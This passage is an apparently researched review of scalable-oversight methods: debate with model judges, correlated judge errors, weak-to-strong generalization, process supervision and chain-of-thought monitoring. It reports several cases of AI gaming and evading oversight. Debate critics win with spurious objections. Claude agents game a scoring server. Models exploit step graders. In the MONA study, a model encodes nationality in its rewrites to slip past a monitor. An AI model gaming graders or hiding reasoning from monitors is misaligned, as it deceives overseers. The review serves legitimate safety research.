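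The judge seems to have been one of the things that limited training. Kenton and colleagues first used the true answers to reward the critic for telling right solutions from wrong ones, and it learned to do so accurately. It improved only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the frozen judge of the truth. The judge and critic had similar architectures and training data, and Kenton and colleagues warn that a larger gap between judge and debater might produce different kinds of failure.

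### Better answers from a worse judge

A solver can improve while its judge gets worse. Wells and colleagues (2026), whose concurrent experiments Kenton and colleagues discuss, trained a smaller model by debate on easier mathematics problems. Its solutions improved, but its critic learned to win with spurious objections, and the judge rejected more and more correct work. The solver could still learn because reinforcement learning responds to differences in reward. If a judge approves 30% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones, it rejects most solutions, but correct ones still earn more reward on average.

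Kenton and colleagues attribute part of the contrast with their own results to the starting model. Wells and colleagues used a model that could already solve most of the problems, so they had to weaken it by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. They distinguish starting conditions, which include the model's weights and instructions, from the dynamics that the debate's rules create. They suspect that the influence of starting conditions may fade as training continues, while the rules keep shaping what the debaters learn. They would expect other models to behave similarly in their game, because the critic gained only when the judge rejected the solution and also had the last word.

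On this view, a flaw in the rules is likely to reappear with a successor, and a developer can look for it now. Starting conditions still matter if the debaters are too weak for the dynamics to begin, as Guan and Hou's small models were.

Researchers disagree about whether the critic needs to be trained. Arcadia Alignment imitated training by generating many solutions and selecting those that the judge scored highest. This selection raised accuracy by about 20 points on visual puzzles but lowered it on programming problems, because the judge scored some wrong solutions higher than right ones. Adding a critic reversed this loss, but selecting the critic's most effective objections brought no measurable further gain. Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, report that in preliminary training runs, fixed critics worked no better than no critic.

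Reinforcement learning puts much more pressure on a critic than selection among a few finished solutions does, because training can discover a trick that works on every question. A solver in full training is therefore more likely to eventually learn to get past a fixed critic. Arcadia Alignment's main experiments also covered only 28 questions. If fixed critics were enough, existing language models could serve as both critic and judge, and the new system would only have to produce solutions. Otherwise, it would also have to learn to write criticisms the judge can follow.

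### How far ahead the debaters can be

Elasky and colleagues examined when a critic helps a weaker judge decide whether a solution is right. They did not train anything on the verdicts, and they let the critic agree with the solution. They scored each judge by macro-F1, which averages how well it identifies right solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones. If 60% of solutions were right, a judge who approved everything would be correct 60% of the time but have a macro-F1 of only about 0.38.

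The table compares debate with a form of consultancy in which the model argues for its own solution. The last two columns show how often judges who reached the right verdict had done some checking of their own.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain in macro-F1 (points) | Checking in consultancy | Checking in debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
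| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

In the top three pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. Neither condition held in the bottom two pairs, so the experiment cannot show which matters more, and five pairs are too few to establish a rule. The gain also depends on the wording of the instructions, and fell to 7.3 points for the first pair when the judge had a simpler prompt.

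Most of the improvement came from catching wrong solutions, which training would otherwise reward. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further exchanges changed few verdicts.

A later update by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, added mathematics problems and reported gains in five of eight combinations of models and tasks. One of the new gains came from the gpt-oss pair, with a macro-F1 of 0.746 after a debate and 0.682 after a consultancy. But the score was 0.750 when the judge read the solution with no argument, so debate had only avoided the harm done by one-sided advocacy. Judges also did much worse when the critic was wrong, and Elasky and colleagues suspect that judges who seemed to be checking the critic were often just accepting its view. Critics tend to be wrong on harder questions, though, which would explain some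 of the drop.

A judge therefore benefits from debaters that know more than it does, provided it can still check what they say. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* studies how the success of oversight changes as the gap in ability grows. It measures general ability by ratings on Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare chatbots, and uses the Elo system from chess, in which a player rated 400 points above an opponent should win ten games for each one lost. For a debater 400 points above the judge, the paper estimates that oversight by debate succeeds 51.7% of the time, compared with 50% for a judge who picks a side at random, and that the success rate falls as the gap widens.

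The estimate comes from curves fitted to games between language models. In those games, models with more general ability were better judges but hardly better debaters, so improving the judge may help more than the estimate suggests. How the curves would apply to a successor is unclear, because a system that doesn't chat would have no Chatbot Arena rating, and its skill as a debater might depend more on its general ability.

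Another way to deal with a weak judge is to give it less to decide. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had two stronger models look for the exact point on which they disagreed, and let either one adopt the other's answer. On expert-level questions, weaker model judges were right 62.1% of the time with this method and 49.2% with standard debate. When the two models agree, the judge mostly endorses their answer, so the outcome depends far more on them than on the judge. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models reason reliably and follow instructions. Developers want oversight partly because they can't assume this, and they would have even less reason to assume it of an unfamiliar kind of system.

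### Judges that make the same mistakes

Several judges protect against one judge's errors only if the others do not share them. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested this by training a small Qwen model on school mathematics with itself as the judge. The model had to answer without first working through the problem, which kept its accuracy low. During training, the judge's approval rate rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%.

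The wrong answers also convinced judges that played no part in the training. Llama, from a different developer, accepted 48% of wrong answers before the last round of training and 57% afterwards. For Google's Gemma, the figure rose from 76% to 92%. A panel that approved an answer only if Qwen, Llama and Gemma all accepted it still approved 55% of the wrong answers. When Zhou made the panel's verdict the reward, the model learned to produce answers that all three judges accepted, and a larger judge outside the panel also accepted more wrong answers.

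This experiment was unusually severe because the model was wrong about 80% of the time, and the gap between approval and accuracy can't exceed the share of wrong answers. When the model could reason step by step, it was right about 84% of the time before training, and the gap afterwards was only about nine points. Zhou also trained against judges that saw no opposing argument, and points out that debate works differently because a second model can expose the error.

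Zhou cut the share of wrong answers accepted from 72% to 1% by having the judge write down its own answer before comparing that answer with the one it was evaluating. This worked because the judge could solve 93% of the problems by itself. In a similar test on programming problems, the smallest judge did worse when it had to write its own solution first, because its solutions were mostly wrong. The method is therefore least useful on tasks that are too hard for the judge, which are the tasks debate is meant for.

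Shared errors are common without any such training. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had ten model judges choose the better of two responses and measured how strongly their errors were correlated, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that they always err together. They converted the average correlation ρ into an effective number of independent judges:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

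With ten judges and an average correlation of 0.206, this gives 10 / 2.85, or about 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were worth only about 1.4 independent judges. This effective number measures how much evidence the votes contain and does not predict how often the majority will be right. Adding five weaker models to six leading ones doubled the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8, but a majority vote of the three leading models alone was still more accurate than one of all eleven, at 93.3% compared with 91.5%. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) similarly found that a panel of nine was worth 2.0 to 2.4 independent votes and that its best member outperformed the whole panel.

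Researchers have not agreed on what causes the shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more overlap among models that were individually accurate, came from the same developer or used the same base architecture. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, leading models from different companies shared errors about as much as models from the same company. If architecture causes much of the overlap, a judge built on a new architecture should be somewhat more independent. But *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models' errors also correlated with those of decision models, another kind of automated judge. Its data could not separate the influence of training from other explanations, such as unwritten grading conventions.

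### A language model judging something else

If debate uses a language model as the judge, the judge must be able to read what the successor produces. If the successor gave its answers as sensor readings or plans for a robot's movements, developers might need another model to turn them into text, and the judge would then be assessing the translation. A debater could point out a mistranslation only if it could read the translation too.

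The developer also has to know the judge's biases. Elasky and colleagues mention that model judges are known to favour answers in a certain position, longer answers and answers they wrote themselves. Researchers measured these biases mainly on text written by language models, and a model with a new architecture might write in ways that trigger other biases. Kenton and colleagues set their word limits by trial and error to counter the preference for longer answers. The limits that balanced the game between two Gemini models might not balance it with a new debater.

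The rules of debate don't require a particular judge, so developers could retrain the judge on the successor's outputs. They already replace language models every few months, and Arnesen and colleagues trained their judge on human verdicts. Retraining would probably deal with unfamiliar formats and with biases that people can spot. But it needs trustworthy verdicts, which are available only for questions that people can judge or whose answers they already know. Developers would still be unsure whether the judge remained reliable on harder questions, as they are with language models today.

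Developers could also build the judge from the new kind of AI. It would read the debaters' outputs without difficulty, as Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite did for a larger model in its family, but it might share their blind spots. In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, the judge and the critic always came from the same family of models, and they warn that the two may fail on the same questions. The first judge of the new kind would also have no trusted predecessor of that kind. Developers could train a small one on tasks that people can check and use it to judge a larger one, but each later judge would depend on the one before it.

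The conditions that Elasky and colleagues identified suggest a way to test any proposed judge. On questions with known answers, a developer can measure whether the critic tells right answers from wrong ones better than the judge does, and whether the judge checks the critic's claims. This requires only the debates and the answers, not access to model internals. The scores of today's language models would not carry over to a successor, but a developer could repeat the test before the first training run, and again during training to see whether the judge was getting worse.

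## Weak-to-strong generalization and what pretraining supplies

In weak-to-strong generalization, a weak supervisor labels examples without the stronger models' arguments that help a judge in a debate. A stronger model is trained on those labels, mistakes included, and has to outperform the supervisor. This seems the easiest protocol to move to a new kind of AI, because it needs neither readable arguments nor a way to split questions up, but it may depend on pretraining. Its success is usually explained by pretraining having already taught the stronger model most of what it needs, and a successor might not have had that pretraining.

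### A small model in the supervisor's place

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, wanted to know how people could supervise models more capable than themselves. They worked at OpenAI and had no such models to practise on, so they had a small language model supervise a large one. For each task, they fine-tuned the small model on correct answers and then had it label new examples. They fine-tuned the large model, the student, on these weak labels alone. Finally, they fine-tuned another copy of the large model on correct answers, to find the ceiling that the student could reach with perfect supervision. The main measure is the performance gap recovered:

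PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the ceiling is 90% and the student reaches 75%, the PGR is 15/30, or 50%. A student that only matches its supervisor has a PGR of 0.

All the models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest was pretrained with about ten million times as much computation as the smallest. Burns and colleagues tested them on 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions, on finding the best next move in chess puzzles, and on reward modelling, which here meant predicting which of two ChatGPT answers a person preferred.

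| Task | PGR with weak labels alone | PGR with the best additions |
|---|---|---|
| Language questions | typically about 50% for GPT-4; about 25% at the widest gap | nearly 80% at the widest gap |
| Chess puzzles | near 0 with the smallest supervisors, over 40% when the gap is small | higher, especially for large students |
| Reward modelling | about 10%, almost never over 20% | 30–40%, with some help from correct answers |

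Students outperformed their supervisors in almost every setting. Larger students recovered more of the gap on language questions but less on chess, where some students with very weak supervisors did worse than the same model without fine-tuning. Burns and colleagues improved the chess results by having each model label puzzles for a slightly larger one. This method helped only a little on language questions and not at all on reward modelling. The poor reward-modelling results matter most in practice because developers use reward models to train assistants. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary training on human feedback would probably scale poorly to superhuman models.

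The biggest improvement on language questions came from letting the student trust itself. Burns and colleagues added a confidence term to the training objective, which has the same effect as replacing each weak label with a blend:

target = (1 − α) × weak label + α × student's own verdict

For the largest students, α rises to 0.75 early in training. Suppose the supervisor assigns an answer a 30% chance of being right, but the student's verdict is "right" (counted as 1). The target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1, or about 83%, so training moves the student towards its own verdict. The method also uses the fact that half of the answers are right, so it suits questions with only a few possible answers. It would be a poor choice for a student that starts with random weights, because its early verdicts would be noise.

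In 2026, AI agents almost closed the gap in one setting. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes an experiment on a chat dataset in which a Qwen model with half a billion parameters supervised one with 4 billion. Two human researchers spent seven days on four promising methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Claude agents then worked for another five days (800 hours in total) and reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000 (Import AI, April 2026).

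The agents could send their attempts to a server for scoring. Computing a PGR score requires correct answers, which nobody would have for work beyond human ability. A long search for high scores can also find tricks that fit only one dataset. Anthropic reported that the agents gamed the score in ways it had not anticipated, and warned about overfitting. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the gains vanished in production. The result is still good evidence that weak labels can draw out nearly all of a student's ability on a particular dataset, though the student was a pretrained language model, as it was in 2023.

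### Knowledge that was already there

Burns and colleagues argue that a student can be more accurate than the labels it learns from because the labels teach it little and mostly indicate which of its existing abilities to use. A model that can write complicated code, for example, probably already has some grasp of whether code does what the user asked. The supervisor then only has to elicit that knowledge, and even flawed labels can be enough to identify it.

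Several of their results fit this explanation. The largest models could do many of the language tasks about as well with five correct examples in the prompt as after full fine-tuning, so they must have already learned most of the material. Larger students also copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes, although they had more capacity to copy them. Training on weak labels also made the right answers easier to extract from the student's activations. Burns and colleagues measured this with a linear probe, a very simple classifier trained on a model's activations while the model stays fixed. Probes trained on correct answers were right 72% of the time on the original student and 78% after it had trained on weak labels. Full fine-tuning on correct answers gave 82%.

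The kind of mistakes in the labels matters as much as their number. When the supervisor's mistakes were random, the student could not predict them and became much more accurate than the labels, but it learned mistakes that were easy to predict. In the most extreme test, Burns and colleagues added the supervisor's verdict to every question, so that the student could copy it. The PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 without the confidence term, and from about 0.8 to 0.05 with it.

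Burns and colleagues warned that their setup might be too easy. Their main worry about the training data was pretraining leakage. The models had probably been trained on science questions much like those in the tests, and their chess data contained games by players rated 1800 or more, a strong club level. The pretraining data therefore already contained human-level answers, but it would not contain examples of superhuman abilities. A model that acquired those abilities another way, such as by reinforcement learning, might have them in a form that is harder to elicit with labels.

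They also pointed out that nobody knew how superhuman models would be built, and that such models might have different inductive biases. An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to prefer some patterns over others when several fit the data. A language model trained on flawed labels for "honest answer" may settle on honesty because the concept is familiar from its pretraining text. Another kind of system might settle on a different pattern that fits the labels equally well.

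### The same experiment with images

Leakage is easier to rule out with images. In an appendix, Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an early image classifier, to label photographs for two newer student models. The students had been pretrained with DINO, a method that learns from images without labels, so they had never been trained on category names. Burns and colleagues trained only a linear layer on top of the students' fixed features, using 40,000 photographs.

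| Student | Supervisor's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 58% |
| DINO ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 42% |

The effect therefore doesn't depend on language, or on having seen the task in pretraining. It doesn't seem to depend on one network design either, because ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, which scans an image with small filters, and ViT-B/8 is a Transformer. Guo, Chen and colleagues have since applied the method to other large vision models in *Vision Superalignment* (2024). But the DINO students had still learned from many images before they saw a label, so the experiment doesn't test whether the effect needs pretraining.

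### A student that starts at random

*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens without that head start. It uses a single-index model, a standard simplification in which the right label depends on only one weighted sum of the inputs. Suppose 10,000 numbers describe each answer from an AI assistant. To label an answer, we multiply each number by its weight, add the results, and pass the total through a fixed curve. The student knows the curve but has to find the weights, which means finding one direction in a space with 10,000 dimensions.

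Yao and colleagues consider hard concepts, whose curves have no overall straight-line or U-shaped trend that could help a student find the right direction. An example is z³ − 3z, which rises, falls and rises again, with neither trend on typical inputs. A student that starts with random weights will almost certainly point nearly at right angles to the target. In 10,000 dimensions, the correlation between a random direction and the right one is typically about 0.01, where 1 would be a perfect match.

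Their negative result adapts a theorem by Jones-McCormick and colleagues. If the number of examples grows only in proportion to the number of dimensions, training leaves a randomly initialised student about where it started, even when every label is correct. Without pretraining, a student trained on correct labels therefore scores lower than the supervisor, and it has no hidden ability for weak labels to elicit.

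The theorem concerns how much training a hard concept requires and doesn't show that learning it is impossible. In a standard version of the model, ordinary training can find the direction for the easiest of these hard concepts with roughly d² examples, where d is the number of dimensions (Awano and Suzuki, 2026, *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*). For 10,000 dimensions, that is on the order of 100 million examples. People could not supply that many careful judgements, though a simulator could produce that many rewards.

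Yao and colleagues represent pretraining by a much simpler procedure, which finds the direction in which unlabelled data vary most. If that direction is close enough to the target, the student starts inside a region where the pull towards the right answer is stronger than the errors in the weak labels. They prove that it then stays in the region, and that its expected squared distance from the target is at most

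s × D₀ + (1 − s) × D∞

plus a term that vanishes as the number of dimensions grows. Here D₀ is the squared distance at the edge of the region, D∞ is a lower floor set by the supervisor's bias and the noise of training, and s starts at 1 and shrinks as training continues. If D₀ is 0.2, D∞ is 0.05 and s has fallen to a half, the bound is 0.125. More training on the same supervisor's labels can't push the bound below the floor.

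The proof guarantees this only for students that start within 0.6 to 6.1 degrees of the target, depending on the curve, but in simulations the region extended to about 50 degrees. A random start is close to 90 degrees away. The theorem limits how far the student ends up from the target, so the student beats its supervisor only if the supervisor is further away than that. Yao and colleagues argue that a weak model isn't guaranteed to be inside the region. This is plausible, but it doesn't prove that the model is outside.

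The warm start also depends on what the pretraining data contain. If the unlabelled data vary mostly in ways unrelated to the task, pretraining points the student in an unhelpful direction. In the simulations, students beat the supervisor only when the main direction in the data was aligned closely enough with the target.

To check this on real models, Yao and colleagues used checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during pretraining. They trained each of 154 checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, two openly available language models with about 7 billion weights each, on labels from a 1-billion-weight model of the same family. The task was to predict which answers people would find more helpful or less harmful. Weak-to-strong generalization essentially failed for the earliest checkpoints, including roughly the first 15 of Pythia's. Accuracy improved with further pretraining,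 then eventually levelled off and fluctuated.

A linear probe's accuracy on a checkpoint was a good predictor of how well that checkpoint would later learn from weak labels. For Pythia on the harmlessness task, it accounted for about 90% of the variation, and it was a better predictor than the usual measure of progress in pretraining. Part of this pattern comes from the experiment's design. Yao and colleagues kept each checkpoint fixed and trained only a linear layer on top, so a student with poor features could not learn better ones. Full fine-tuning might have succeeded somewhat earlier in pretraining. The tests also covered only helpfulness and harmlessness, not mathematics or code.

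Awano and Suzuki show that pretraining can be useful even when it only narrows down the answer. In their model, pretraining identifies a small subspace that contains the right direction. The student can then find that direction with about s^(3/2) examples, where s is the dimension of the subspace, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. When s is 100, that is about 1,000 examples, and the number doesn't change even if the full space has 10,000 dimensions. This supports the idea of elicitation, since the student learns the target from weak labels only because pretraining has narrowed the search. The proof assumes that the student draws nearly all its practice examples from the right subspace, which requires rough information about the task.

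### Large students that start from nothing

Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*, proved that a student can beat its supervisor without any pretraining. Their models have two layers. The first has random weights that never change, and training adjusts only the second. A network with m units computes

f(x) = (1/√m) × Σ wᵢ σ(uᵢ · x)

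where the uᵢ are the random weights, the wᵢ are the trained ones, and σ is a simple fixed function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. This resembles the DINO experiment, with random features in place of learned ones. The supervisor and the student differ only in the number of units. The student starts with every wᵢ at zero and trains on the supervisor's outputs.

The student improves on those outputs because it learns some patterns much faster than others. By time t, it has learned a share 1 − e^(−ψt) of a pattern, where ψ measures how readily this kind of network learns it. At t = 5, the student has learned over 99% of a pattern with ψ = 1 but only 5% of one with ψ = 0.01. The supervisor has too few units to represent the target exactly, and many of its errors are patterns the student learns slowly. If training stops at the right time, the student has learned most of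 the target and few of the errors, but with long enough training it reproduces the supervisor's outputs, including the errors.

However, the student's error can't fall much below the square of the supervisor's, when errors are measured so that a network that always outputs zero scores 1. A supervisor with an error of 0.1 can produce a student with an error of about 0.01 at best. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) derives formulas for the error at every stopping time and shows that the student can reach this limit when the target has a single level of complexity. When the target mixes several levels, the best stopping time for one part can be wrong for another, and the student may fall short. If the supervisor has too few units to learn the target at all, the student hardly improves on the supervisor.

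Choosing when to stop training is also a practical problem. Burns and colleagues found that, on language questions, stopping when the student's true accuracy peaked raised the PGR by 15 percentage points compared with training to the end. Stopping when the student best matched the weak labels raised it by only about 5 points. A developer without correct answers has to use something like the second rule.

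These proofs don't contradict Yao and colleagues' results, because the students have different amounts of data and have to learn different things. A random-feature student doesn't have to find a direction. It only adjusts the weights on a huge supply of ready-made features, and this training has no bad starting points. In Oliveira and Paquette's analysis, the student has infinitely many units and unlimited examples. In d dimensions, the supervisor needs more than about dᵏ units to learn a target of complexity k, which is 100 million units when d is 10,000 and k is 2. Yao and colleagues' student has to find one direction from a number of examples only proportional to d. Size can therefore replace pretraining when features and labels are plentiful, but a student learning hard concepts from few labels needs a better starting point.

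Yao and colleagues take a similar view in their appendix. They accept that weak-to-strong generalization can arise without pretraining in some theoretical settings, but argue that pretraining makes it reliable in language models. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) adds another such setting by analyzing a simple convolutional network that supervises a more flexible one. Medvedev and colleagues say their limit on improvement no longer applies if the student starts from a pretrained model, so pretraining can help even a student large enough to improve without it.

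| Student | Language | Pretraining | Beats its supervisor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 family | yes | on text | usually |
| DINO image models | no | on images | yes |
| Earliest Pythia checkpoints | yes | very little | no |
| Single-index model, random start | no | none | not on hard concepts with few examples |
| Very wide random-feature network | no | none | yes, if training stops in time |

### Which successors would keep the effect

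Weak-to-strong generalization would very probably persist in a new network design pretrained on text. It has appeared in Transformers and in a convolutional network, and architecture plays little part in the theories that explain it.

Weak-to-strong generalization would probably carry over to a world model pretrained on video for some concepts but not others. Suppose such a model controls a hospital robot, and nurses label short clips of its work. Its pretraining videos include many falling objects, so a few hundred imperfect labels for "about to drop the tray" should be enough to pick out something it already represents. "The patient did not agree to this" is much harder to see on video, so the model might instead learn a visible sign that often accompanies refusal, such as a raised hand. It would then reproduce the nurses' labels without having learned the concept of consent. The DINO result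 supports the prediction for concepts the model already represents, but only for categories of objects in photographs.

Weak-to-strong generalization would be most at risk in an agent that learned everything from reward, because the agent would represent whatever helped it earn reward and perhaps little else. A warehouse robot rewarded for every parcel it delivers would need to know which floors are slippery, and weak labels about slippery floors might elicit that knowledge well. It would have no such reason to learn what makes the people around it uncomfortable. For that concept, it would be like the randomly initialized student, however capable it was at moving parcels. Developers could collect far more labels, rely on the agent's size and stop training early, or first pretrain it on recordings of people. Only pretraining would give it the concept before developers had to use the scarce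 human labels.

Even then, the loss would not be total, because some rewards force an agent to learn about people. An agent rewarded for negotiating with people, for example, would probably need a good idea of what they want. A developer could find out what a particular agent has learned by repeating the checkpoint study on it, whether or not other systems arrive at similar concepts. If a linear probe trained on a few thousand correctly labeled examples can't find a concept in the agent, weak labels are unlikely to do better.

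A successor trained without human text might have the advantage of copying fewer of its supervisors' mistakes. A language model has read enough to predict how people make mistakes, so it could learn to give the answers its supervisors would give, errors included. Burns and colleagues expected this to be a bigger problem for future models than for the students in their experiments, whose supervisors were small language models that the students had never been trained to imitate. A system trained on sensor data would know less about human error, so many of its supervisors' mistakes might be as unpredictable to it as random ones, which are the easiest for a student to overcome. It would still learn simple and consistent mistakes. For example, if the nurses always approved the faster of two movements, a system that could measure speed would soon learn to move fast.

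## Supervising reasoning and sub-tasks written out as text

The labels in weak-to-strong generalization cover only a model's final answers, which makes them a form of outcome supervision. Process supervision grades the separate steps instead. Suppose a baker buys 3 bags of flour, each holding 1.5 kg, and uses 2 kg. A model works out how much is left:

1. 3 + 1.5 = 4.5, so the baker has 4.5 kg.
2. 4.5 − 2 = 2.5, so 2.5 kg is left.

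The answer is right, but the model should have multiplied in the first step. Adding happens to give the same number here. Outcome supervision gives the solution full marks, which reinforces a method that would make 4 bags weigh 5.5 kg instead of 6. Process supervision marks the first step wrong.

### Grading mathematics step by step

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two approaches on school problems like this one. The language model had 70 billion weights and wrote each step on its own line. People marked the first serious mistake in each of 1,560 solutions, and a reward model learned from these marks to grade steps. A second reward model learned only from whether the final answers were right.

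| How the model learned | Reward model that helped pick the answer | Wrong answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for right final answers | none | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating people's worked solutions | none | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Imitating people's worked solutions | trained on final answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitating people's worked solutions | trained on steps | 14.1% | 3.5% |

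The last column gives the share of right answers that came with at least one wrong step, an error that checking answers would miss. Imitating worked solutions barely changed the number of wrong answers but seems to have reduced flawed reasoning, although the raters disagreed too often for the exact percentages to mean much. Surprisingly, the reward model trained only on final answers improved the reasoning almost as much as the one trained on steps. Its scores agreed better with people's marks on the steps than with its own training labels. Uesato and colleagues warned that this might be specific to their dataset. In easy problems a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer, so a reward model can probably learn to recognise wrong steps from the answers alone.

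The two kinds of grader differed more on harder problems. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected about 800,000 human marks on the steps of 75,000 solutions to 12,000 competition problems. A grader trained on these marks picked one of many attempts at each test problem, and chose correctly 78.2% of the time. On exam questions outside the training material, it scored 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for a grader trained on final answers and 61.3% for a majority vote. Solutions like the baker's help explain the difference, because they teach a grader trained on final answers to approve bad reasoning.

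Models have long been able to solve these problems, and the method has changed too. *PRO-Step* (2026) recounts that later researchers automated the marking because human marks are expensive. In one common method, a model completes the solution many times from a given step, and the step's score is the share of attempts that reach the right answer. If 6 of 8 attempts succeed, the step scores 0.75. The baker's first step would score well, because anyone who continues from 4.5 kg gets the right answer. Automated marks of this kind apply outcome supervision to each step, so they miss the error that process supervision should catch.

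*PRO-Step* also notes that most work on step grading still concerns formal reasoning, where logic determines whether a step is correct. For agents that act in the world, a single action is rarely right or wrong by itself, so researchers estimate its value from the eventual outcome, as *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes. Training against a step grader also has to be limited because, according to *VeriGate* (2026), models trained directly on its scores can learn to exploit its systematic flaws. This is the same problem as judge hacking in debate.

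### Summarising a book in pieces

Process supervision divides one solution into steps, whereas amplification divides a task into smaller tasks. The main test of amplification with a language model was summarising whole novels. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) used versions of GPT-3, which could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time, to summarise books that averaged over 100,000 words.

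A simple program cut each book into passages, and the model summarised each passage. The program then joined several summaries for the model to summarise, and repeated this until one summary remained. If each round makes the text ten times shorter, three rounds reduce a book of 200,000 words to 200. People wrote example summaries and compared pairs of the model's summaries, and the model trained on both. At every level, people judged a summary only against the text the model had been given, so nobody had to read the book. Wu and colleagues estimated that collecting the same feedback on whole books would have cost over 50 times as much per example.

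For the final test, people read 40 full books, the most popular of 2020, which were too recent for GPT-3 to have seen, and rated summaries of them from 1 to 7. The best model scored 6 on just over 5% of its summaries and 5 on just over 15%, but its average was well below that of human summaries. Summaries of whole books scored much lower than summaries of single passages, because mistakes in the passage summaries accumulated as the model combined those summaries into larger ones. Training the model on every level of summary worked no better than training it on only the first few passages and the summary that combined them.

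Some of the errors came from splitting the text. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand, and the model reported a marriage proposal, although the rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants to dance. A resentment that builds through many small details could also be lost, because no single detail is important enough to include in a chapter summary. As in Ought's trials with film reviews, a better model would not restore what the splitting removed, but a successor that could take in a whole book would need fewer pieces.

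The experiment was also simpler than full amplification. A fixed program split the task, and Wu and colleagues never trained the model to summarise a book in one go. The experiment still shows that people can supervise a task too long for them to check, provided each piece makes sense on its own.

### Whether the written steps drive the answer

All these methods need the model's work to come in separate steps that a person can read and that the answer depends on. Developers can train a model to separate its steps, as Lightman and colleagues did by having theirs start each step on a new line. They have less control over whether the answer depends on those steps. It did in the book experiment, because the model that wrote the last summary saw only the summaries below it. But a model that reasons in one continuous text can reread the question at any point and do part of the work in its activations,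 so it could write a wrong step and ignore it.

Researchers call this text the model's chain of thought. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a paper with authors from several leading developers, that reading it gives people a chance to notice when a model intends to misbehave. They call this chance "new and fragile" and ask developers to consider how their design decisions might affect it. Hashim (2026) explains in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* why the text should often be informative. A model can do only so much computation before it produces its next token, so when a problem requires more, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back. At least some of the written steps must then contribute to the answer.

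The first large tests were encouraging. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) reported that monitoring a model's chain of thought can reveal misbehaviour far more effectively than monitoring only its actions and outputs. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* (March 2026) found that models could seldom control their written reasoning when asked to, which suggested they would also struggle to disguise it.

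Later results were less reassuring. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) gave leading models filler, a fixed string of irrelevant tokens, before they answered. The models used the extra tokens for computation that mattered to the answer but left no readable trace. Ward, Gould and Woodruff, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, measured how long a task models can complete without written reasoning, and found that the length had doubled roughly every year. As it grows, models need written reasoning for fewer tasks.

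Training can also lead a model to put information into its text that a reader will miss. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) had a Gemini model review invented loan applications. The model rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based only on the rewrite. Nationality always predicted the profitable decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the rewrite.

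After ordinary reinforcement learning, the model almost never triggered the monitor, yet it made better decisions than it could have without knowing the applicant's nationality. When the researchers changed only the nationality on each form, its performance dropped sharply. The model had learned to describe the same finances warmly for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one. Each sentence was readable and the decision depended on the rewrite, but an overseer reading for the plain meaning would have found nothing wrong. Farquhar and colleagues once reversed the monitor's reward by accident and got much the same result, so this behavior came mainly from the reward for profitable decisions.

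Developers may be able to counter some of this. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards a chain of thought for carrying information about the model's output, without using a monitor's verdicts. This training helped in all three models whose written reasoning the researchers had deliberately made less informative. The method is promising for models that reason in text, but it can't help with a model that writes no reasoning.

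### Reasoning that stays in numbers

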